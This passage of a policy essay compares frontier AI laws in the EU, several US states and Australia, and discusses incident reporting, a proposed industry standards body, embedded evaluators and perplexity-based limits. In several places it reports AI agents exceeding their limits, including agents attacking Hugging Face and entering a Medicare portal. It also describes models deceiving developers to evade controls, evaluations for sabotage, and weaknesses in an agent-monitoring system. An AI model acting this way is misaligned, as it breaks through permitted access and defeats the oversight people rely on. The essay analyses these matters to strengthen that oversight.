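Whether a law applies also depends on how much compute a model's training took. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4 is above both thresholds, GPT-5 is above only the European one, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 is below both. Since companies rarely publish their training compute, officials may have to take a developer's word for whether the law applies to it. California's Department of Technology must review the state law's definitions every year from 2027 and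 consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

Kwon and Casper (2026) compare the European, Californian and New York laws in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and find New York's RAISE Act nearly identical to California's SB 53 on internal use. Illinois borrowed from both states' laws in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires annual independent audits.

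Australia has announced a policy but has not published a bill. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties: secure models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework, and adapt as the standards change. A new regulator would enforce them with technical help from the AI Safety Institute.

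| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Australia's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly those with revenue over $500m | Much as in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined |
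| Trigger for a detailed report on a model | Placing it on the market | Release to a third party | Release to a third party | Release to a third party | Not set |
| Reports on internal use | Mainly the general safety framework | Risk summaries, usually quarterly | Quarterly risk summaries | Risk summaries, usually quarterly | Not set |
| Deadline for incidents | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | "Rapidly" |
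| Who receives incident reports | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Australian government |
| Who checks | AI Office | No independent verifier | No independent verifier | Outside auditor, every year | Independent evaluators and the regulator |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | "Significant", not set |
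| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | Legislation planned for 2027 |

The Illinois details come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed text. The sponsor's statement after the signing, the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, confirms the two deadlines. The European deadline comes from the voluntary Code, but companies that haven't signed it must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

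### Models that never leave the company

Several of these duties begin when a developer "deploys" a model or "places it on the market". Kwon and Casper asked whether these terms cover a model that only the developer's staff use. They examined the laws as of January 2026, before Illinois passed its law.

The EU AI Act probably covers AI that a company uses only internally. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service in the EU, which by the Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use". The case is harder to make for general-purpose models, because the article on scope mentions them only in connection with the market. However, Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that connects an internal model to its tools and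 servers has probably done this. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up development of the next commercial model would not qualify.

Much of this reading is untested, and it leaves unclear which reports companies must file for internal models. Kwon and Casper say the Code requires its detailed Model Reports only when a company places a model on the market, so for internal models the regulator mainly sees a high-level description of safety procedures. But if Recital 97 treats an internal model as placed on the market, the company would seem to have to file a detailed report for it too.

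California and New York define "deploy" as giving a model to a third party, so internal use never triggers the public transparency report. Both laws cover internal use through other requirements. In its framework, the developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". The developer also sends officials its confidential risk summaries and must state in incident reports whether internal use was involved.

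Neither state defines "extensively". If 50 engineers use a new model for two months to write training code, a developer could argue that this is still testing. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, has the largest gap. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that kept its model in-house could ignore the department without breaking that ban. Officials also might not know which companies to ask, since they would need information about a company's models to establish that the law covered it.

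Registration helps a little. New York requires large developers to file a statement every two years, and Illinois will require one every year, but the filings identify only the companies, not the models they use internally. Employees could reveal some of what the filings omit. California and Illinois protect staff who work on safety risks if they report a danger to officials, but Kwon and Casper find no such protection in New York's act.

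Internal models also change constantly. Suppose a company assesses one in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February and gives it new tools. By March its abilities may be very different, although no single change looked important. California and New York let the company set its own criteria for when a change requires disclosure. The EU's Code names some triggers, such as new tools or more computing power, but it also relies on the developer to judge whether a change is material.

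Kwon and Casper suggest basing the disclosure duty on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This targets the right models but depends on the company's description of them. A threshold for the total compute a model uses while running would be easier to verify but a cruder measure of danger. A model that translated documents all month might cross it, while one that rewrote training code overnight might not.

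### One incident under five laws

Suppose all five regimes are in force in 2028 and apply to a developer that has signed the EU's Code. On 1 March, a model that is still in training but has already used more than 10²⁶ FLOP gets into a government website and reads unpublished statistics. Nobody is hurt. Staff find the intrusion in the logs on 20 April.

The three American laws would probably not require an incident report. California and Illinois recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

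- tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

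A model reading some statistics isn't reportable unless it also deceives the developer. Stealing a model's weights isn't reportable either if nobody gets hurt. The next table shows how the deadlines change with the facts, assuming that New York uses the same definition.

| Law | Nobody hurt, no deception | The model seriously deceived its developer | It also put a life in imminent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
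| EU Code of Practice | 25 April, if the breach counts as serious | 25 April, if the breach counts as serious | 25 April at the latest |
| California | No report | 5 May | 21 April |
| New York | No report | 23 April | 21 April |
| Illinois | No report | 23 April | 21 April |
| Australia's proposal | "Rapidly" | "Rapidly" | "Rapidly" |

Even the 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that already meet the definition. If a model endangered a hospital patient without behaving deceptively, the developer might not have to report it under this rule until somebody was injured.

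Australia seems to want a broader definition. Its standards would cover "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions, according to the Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. This would almost certainly include the model in this example, but the standards lack a deadline.

Illinois has a better rule than California for when the reporting period begins. California's 15 days run from when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, which leaves room to argue about how much it must know before it has "discovered" one. Illinois's 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and it can correct its report later. That would make it harder to justify spending a month validating the facts, which is how OpenAI explained its delay in the Medicare case.

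The owner of the website might still not be told. California and Illinois require the developer to tell state officials, and the laws let those officials pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but do not list foreign governments. If the website belonged to Australia, its government would have to depend on American officials, the developer's goodwill or Australian law to find out.

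### Little enforcement to judge yet

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Even a prompt investigation might take longer than the four months since August. California's law has applied since January 2026, but the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of incidents only from January 2027. Illinois has until 2029 to publish a summary.

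Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism seems right about internal models. Officials receive summaries without the underlying test results, and no independent party checks the summaries for accuracy.

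The penalties are also small for a large company. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 53 minutes of revenue, and the European maximum is 3% of turnover, or $300 million. Both fines deter less when a developer expects its violation to go undetected.

### Washington and London still rely on cooperation

No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, as Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Bills on incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress. The White House accord commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for reporting them to a regulator. The Super Intelligence Force, which is not a regulator, is developing a reporting system.

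Lee and Hedlin connect this to the incident-reporting channel that the American and Chinese presidents agreed on in September, since neither government can pass on a warning that its own companies never gave it.

Politicians in Washington have also tried to stop states from regulating AI where federal law does not. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. New York enacted its disclosure law the same month, and Illinois followed in 2026.

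A federal law could be compatible with the state ones. California and Illinois would both let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if officials found it at least roughly as strict. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could also replace the state duties with weaker ones.

A committee of British MPs wants a much stronger law than any of the American ones. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which includes sections on internal deployment and incident reporting. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee complains that Britain has no mandatory reporting of incidents or near misses and that its AI Security Institute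 depends on companies' cooperation. The committee wants a separate regulator with power to pause risky training, and safeguards that apply during development as well as at release. Ministers need not accept its recommendations.

### Objections and replies

Small developers could struggle with paperwork designed for the largest companies. The American laws mostly avoid this through their revenue threshold. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish a short transparency report and report critical incidents, but the main penalties in California and Illinois apply only to large developers. Exempting smaller companies is also risky. California's legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

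Companies also complain about following many different rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a national standard in practice. A developer could meet the shortest reporting deadline in every state and send each one a similar report. Doing the same in Europe and Australia would be harder because they may define incidents differently.

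A report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. California and Illinois exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from their public records laws, and only officials who need the summaries can see them. Developers can also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, if they explain why. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, drugs and nuclear plants already handle secrets of this kind. As a result of these protections, the public learns very little. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed description of an incident might identify the company, so an anonymised annual report may have to be vague.

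Disclosure reports are useful only if agency staff can understand them. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked of the government's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Lee and Hedlin give the main US testing centre's annual budget as $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Chinese agencies have wide powers over companies, but many of the country's best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to models. Illinois partly addresses the problem by charging large developers for the cost of administering its act, but money alone won't quickly produce qualified staff.

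The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to report can make a company incriminate itself. Suppose an incident carries a $1 million fine and hiding it carries another $1 million. If reporting always leads to the fine, a company that reports pays $1 million, while one that stays silent pays $2 million if it is caught and nothing if it isn't. A company that cares only about money will therefore stay silent unless the chance of being caught is above 50%.

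If the regulator cannot use the report to impose the fine and has only a 20% chance of proving the case from other evidence, reporting costs $200,000 on average. Silence is then cheaper only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. The protection makes reporting attractive in many more cases, but it also lets some careless companies escape punishment for the incident itself.

An Australian parliamentary committee recommends protecting companies that are required to report potential unauthorised activity. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators could not use information from these reports to impose penalties, but could still investigate independently and punish a company on other evidence. The committee also wants clear reporting deadlines. The government's 10 November announcement did not mention the protection, although ministers have agreed to explore something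 similar.

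## Standards bodies, auditors and evaluators inside companies

Most disclosure laws make a developer describe its precautions but let the developer judge whether they are good enough. Standards bodies and auditors would make part of that judgement instead, while developers continued to compete. Developers proposed most of the arrangements that appeared in 2026, so critics ask who will write the rules and who will pay the people who check compliance.

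### The body that Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis's plan would keep the leading laboratories separate, although Altman named a merger of them after him. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July 2026, calls for an American standards body under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

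The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. All other models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

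Hassabis anticipates the complaint that developers would be writing their own tests. The body would first design tests with the laboratories, then later write secret ones of its own. He would also let it coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. That is a much larger power than testing, and he doesn't explain who would decide on a slowdown or what would happen to a developer that refused.

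The thresholds would need to be set carefully, because Hassabis wants the body to update them as AI improves. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag the frontier by four months on average. If the thresholds rise with the best models, an open-weight model might avoid review even though a closed model with the same abilities needed it a few months earlier. If the thresholds stay fixed, start-ups will eventually cross them and have to pass tests designed for the largest companies. Fixed thresholds still seem safer, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a stronger model appears.

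The reviews would also come late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal while the company was using them internally, so a check 30 days before release would not have prevented either incident.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei favoured a stronger body, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. A voluntary body can be set up faster. Hassabis hoped to have his running within months, ideally "before year-end", as he said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

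### An industry plan without the government

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most later details come from one report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) repeats that report without independent confirmation.

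The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead alone with a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had apparently not announced a launch by the end of November.

The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are unknown. It's also unclear whether it would keep Hassabis's definition of a frontier laboratory, and so claim to cover companies that had not joined.

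Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share safety research and information about threats, but the forum doesn't approve models or punish anyone. Unless the new authority can do at least one of these, it will mostly duplicate the forum.

Smaller companies fear that a standards body would do too much. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them. An exemption for weaker models would spare Cohere the cost of testing, but only until it built a model good enough to compete with those of the largest laboratories.

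Meta and Nvidia reject the thinking behind the plan. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible" and unscientific. If Meta stayed out, a large American developer would be free to release models without the authority's tests. If Nvidia stayed out, the authority would lack a chip supplier that could give it a penalty developers would fear.

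### What FINRA and INPO can do

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them and watches the markets for manipulation. Its member firms fund it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. But American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Those penalties range from fines to expulsion, which generally puts a firm out of business.

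FINRA's power over members comes from the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

Even a regulator with legal backing can miss serious problems. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his enormous fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business that FINRA did not regulate. A standards authority that tested only the models companies release could likewise miss problems in their unreleased models.

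The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies more on pressure among its members. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police higher standards, and the operators founded INPO that year. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years and rate it. The chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, and the industry's own insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

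Even this pressure worked best when a regulator backed it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's directors that the company's management was at fault, and its top executives soon left.

| | FINRA | INPO | Planned AI authority |
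|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public, by law | Every operator of a US nuclear power plant | Three founders, by choice |
| Government behind it | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | The NRC inspects the same plants and can shut them | None |
| How it gets information | Can demand records and testimony | Sends teams into plants | Not known |
| Pressure on members | Fines, bans and expulsion | Ratings, other chief executives and insurance costs | Not known |
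| What the public sees | Most disciplinary decisions | Very little | Not known |

The planned authority would have neither compulsory membership nor a government agency behind it, and good intentions are unlikely to make up for that. It would also have very few members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without disturbing the market, but if the AI authority expelled Google, it would lose one of its three founders and probably much of its budget.

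INPO's members also had more reason to cooperate than most AI companies do. An accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against every plant, and in INPO's early years most operators had local monopolies, so they did not compete for customers. AI companies also suffer when a rival has a serious accident, since governments may restrict all of them. But they might win that rival's customers, so they have less reason to help it improve.

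The argument for letting an industry write technical standards is that it employs most of the people who understand the technology. Government institutes also have some of this expertise, but not all of them want to regulate. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offers to help develop good practice that could later become formal standards, but says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. Companies could draft tests with such an institute and let a legislature decide whether to make them compulsory.

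### Antitrust law and the White House accord

Without a federal agency behind it, the authority might break competition law by punishing a developer. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to two outside dealers without telling the dealers why. The US Supreme Court held that this violated antitrust law, partly because no government agency could review the exchange's decision. An AI authority that asked Nvidia to stop supplying an expelled developer would face a similar problem. The federal oversight that the companies failed to get could have given them legal protection as well as credibility.

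Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". His suspicion is reasonable, but some kinds of cooperation deserve it more than others. Agreeing on how to test a model is similar to writing technical standards, which many industries do. Antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down much more harshly, because competitors would be limiting what they produce.

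The White House accord of 29 September gave the AI companies some political protection. In *AI #188*, the blogger Mowshowitz reads it as permission for them to meet and agree on safety standards. But a president's encouragement doesn't change antitrust law, and states and private companies can still bring their own lawsuits.

The accord is no stronger as a safety rule, because it sets no penalty for a signatory that fails to hire the auditor it promised. Tam writes in *United States* that several bills in Congress would require independent audits, but that none has become law.

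The companies also interpret the promise broadly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with "auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI has presented four research projects by outside evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord. An audit judges a company's conduct against a written standard, whereas an evaluation may investigate a question that has no written standard, such as whether a model would sabotage its successor. Evaluations are probably more useful at present because the standards barely exist, but a company could sponsor many evaluations without ever receiving a verdict on its overall conduct.

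### California's plans for certifying models and auditors

Two California bills from 2025 tried to create a market for such assessments. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. In the 2025 text, certification was voluntary, and developers of certified models would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The Attorney General could withdraw an organisation's approval if it did its job badly.

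The bill therefore offered a reward instead of a penalty, which might attract developers that fear expensive lawsuits. But certifiers would compete for customers, and those with easier tests could attract more. The bill would also weaken one of the few existing checks on developers by making it harder for people harmed by a certified model to sue.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a public register of AI auditors, provide a way to report their misconduct, and restrict their conflicts of interest. Registration would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not by itself make frontier developers hire an auditor. Illinois will require its large developers to hire one from 2028.

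Who pays an auditor probably matters less than who chooses the auditor. Brokers pay FINRA, but unlike a company that hires its own auditor, a broker who dislikes an examiner can't take the fee elsewhere. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less afterward.

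Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so rechecking might be less effective for AI audits. Still, the planned authority could copy most of this design cheaply by collecting the fees and assigning auditors itself. If it only certifies auditors and lets each developer pick one, the Gujarat results suggest that much of the problem will remain.

### Evaluators inside the companies

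After Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators the access of employees, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began in October with a team from METR. It gave six people company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic has three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator at the top level.

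OpenAI had tried a smaller version during the summer. Two researchers, one each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks studying its system for monitoring agents and found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

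In November it signed agreements with four organisations. The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Evaluator | People and time | What they can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, from July | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | A summary, without independently disclosing what OpenAI removed |
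| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk staff can | Its own reports; it can describe and dispute any removals |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Reports, including the limits on its access |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings about how good those tests are |

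Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) shows what outside evaluators can investigate when they work inside a developer. The team will ask whether training rewards a model for undermining its developer's controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. A tester who sees only the finished product can't answer most of these questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project to find out how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

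The other two agreements are with Goodfire and METR. Goodfire will help find problems during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire partly a consultant. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions.

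Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the projects fall short of what Altman promised. That seems right. Access to particular material for six weeks or four months is useful, but it doesn't let evaluators follow a suspicion into another team's files, as an employee can. OpenAI could still make the projects permanent.

Companies have good reason to limit evaluators' access, because an evaluator could take secrets to a rival. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes this worry more pressing but also puts METR in an unusually good position to compare the two companies' precautions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could reduce the risk without keeping evidence from evaluators.

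Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Its list of evaluators includes the consulting firm Accenture, which agreed in December 2025 to help sell Claude to large businesses, so Accenture's independence will need more explanation than METR's. METR has previously refused payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access, and a developer that disliked a report might not invite the evaluator back.

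METR's team of six may also be too small. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners.

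The amount of material supports him. Fladgate relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded their limits. If one company had 10,000 incident files, six evaluators each reading 20 a day would need about 83 working days to read them all, with no time for other work. They could estimate how common a problem is by reading a random sample, but they might easily miss the most important file.

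The bank comparison also fails because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR's main power is to publish what it finds. Publication could embarrass a company into fixing a monitor, but probably not into abandoning a training run that had cost a billion dollars.

### Proof of safeguards before the next step

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. This would give evaluators something definite to check. OpenAI would base the test for the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. A shared rule would also protect cautious companies. OpenAI says its pause in September came at "a real competitive cost".

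Developers would locate the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of data, so better prediction is the best single sign of progress. He reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each correct token.

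Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The values of −ln p are 0.22, 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. The perplexity is e^1.03, or 2.8, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the last token a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1, the average falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.0.

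The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* give OpenAI's scores. The middle column shows each score converted into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
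| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50–51% | Further major abilities, which it can't name |

The last row is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki wants, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out. He has proposed neither a first limit nor a date. He suggests that before crossing a limit, developers should, for example, achieve a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he has not specified how anyone would measure or verify that achievement.

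Unlike the compute thresholds in existing laws and draft treaties, a perplexity limit would remain effective as training became more efficient, because it measures the result of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes a similar point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for setting a pace. Developers also track a model's prediction errors throughout training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit instead of discovering at release that the model had passed it.

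Comparing rivals' models is much harder. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a competitor's model predicts OpenAI's code as well as the model that scored 0.76, but splits it into 10% more tokens. Its score would be 0.69, because the same total error is spread over more tokens. The competitor would seem to have reached the range where OpenAI expects major new abilities, even though its model is no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this particular problem.

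The laboratories also train on different data. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which its models may predict unusually well because they have learned the company's style. A rival's model might predict that code poorly but do better on medical papers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the laboratories' scores directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers warn that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

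Companies usually have an incentive to cheat on benchmarks to raise their models' scores, but a company close to a limit would have an incentive to lower them. It could do this by choosing a test text unlike its model's training data. An independent tester could prevent this by bringing a secret collection of new text to each company and running the same test on every model. The tester would have to work inside the companies because developers rarely let outsiders use the raw version of a model, before later training.

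This later training is the most serious weakness. A developer can make a model far more capable by teaching it to reason for longer or to work as an agent, without improving the score from its initial training. A company that stopped at 0.76 could therefore keep advancing for some time while obeying the limit. Pachocki acknowledges this and would use other measurements too. Perplexity would work better as a trigger for a full evaluation than as proof that a model below the limit is safe.

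Publishing the scores is risky because the race models suggest that developers may cut more corners when they know a rival is just ahead. OpenAI accepted that its figures would help competitors see where it stands. An auditor could keep each company's scores confidential and report only whether the company had reached a limit. Rivals would then know whether it was keeping the agreement, but not how close it was to overtaking them.

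## An international agency with inspectors

METR can publish what it finds inside a company, but it can't make the company change what it does, and it has no access to developers that refuse it. Governments could sign a treaty giving an international agency the power to inspect developers without their consent and to make them change. Developers would stay separate and continue their work, while inspectors checked that they all kept to agreed limits.

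### What OpenAI has asked for

OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. This agency would inspect the most powerful systems, require audits, and restrict how developers deployed and secured them. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier AI improved each year.

OpenAI returned to the idea several times in 2026, but its description of the agency changed. In February Altman told a summit in India that the world "may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that in May the company supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member. In a plan dated 8 June, OpenAI proposed an organisation that would let the world act together,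 "including slowing frontier development when needed". The Decoder notes that Anthropic had called for the option of a pause a few days earlier.

Altman's next version, in the Financial Times on 1 July, sounds weaker. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him describing a forum that would set standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Analysis alone wouldn't slow anybody down, but the offer of access gives countries a reason to join. The nuclear treaties contain a similar bargain, in which states that give up the bomb get help with civilian nuclear technology.

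*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes OpenAI's preferred route to such a body. State laws would lead to a national standard, which would then become the basis for a global framework led by the United States. This would suit OpenAI because its own government would have the most influence over the rules.

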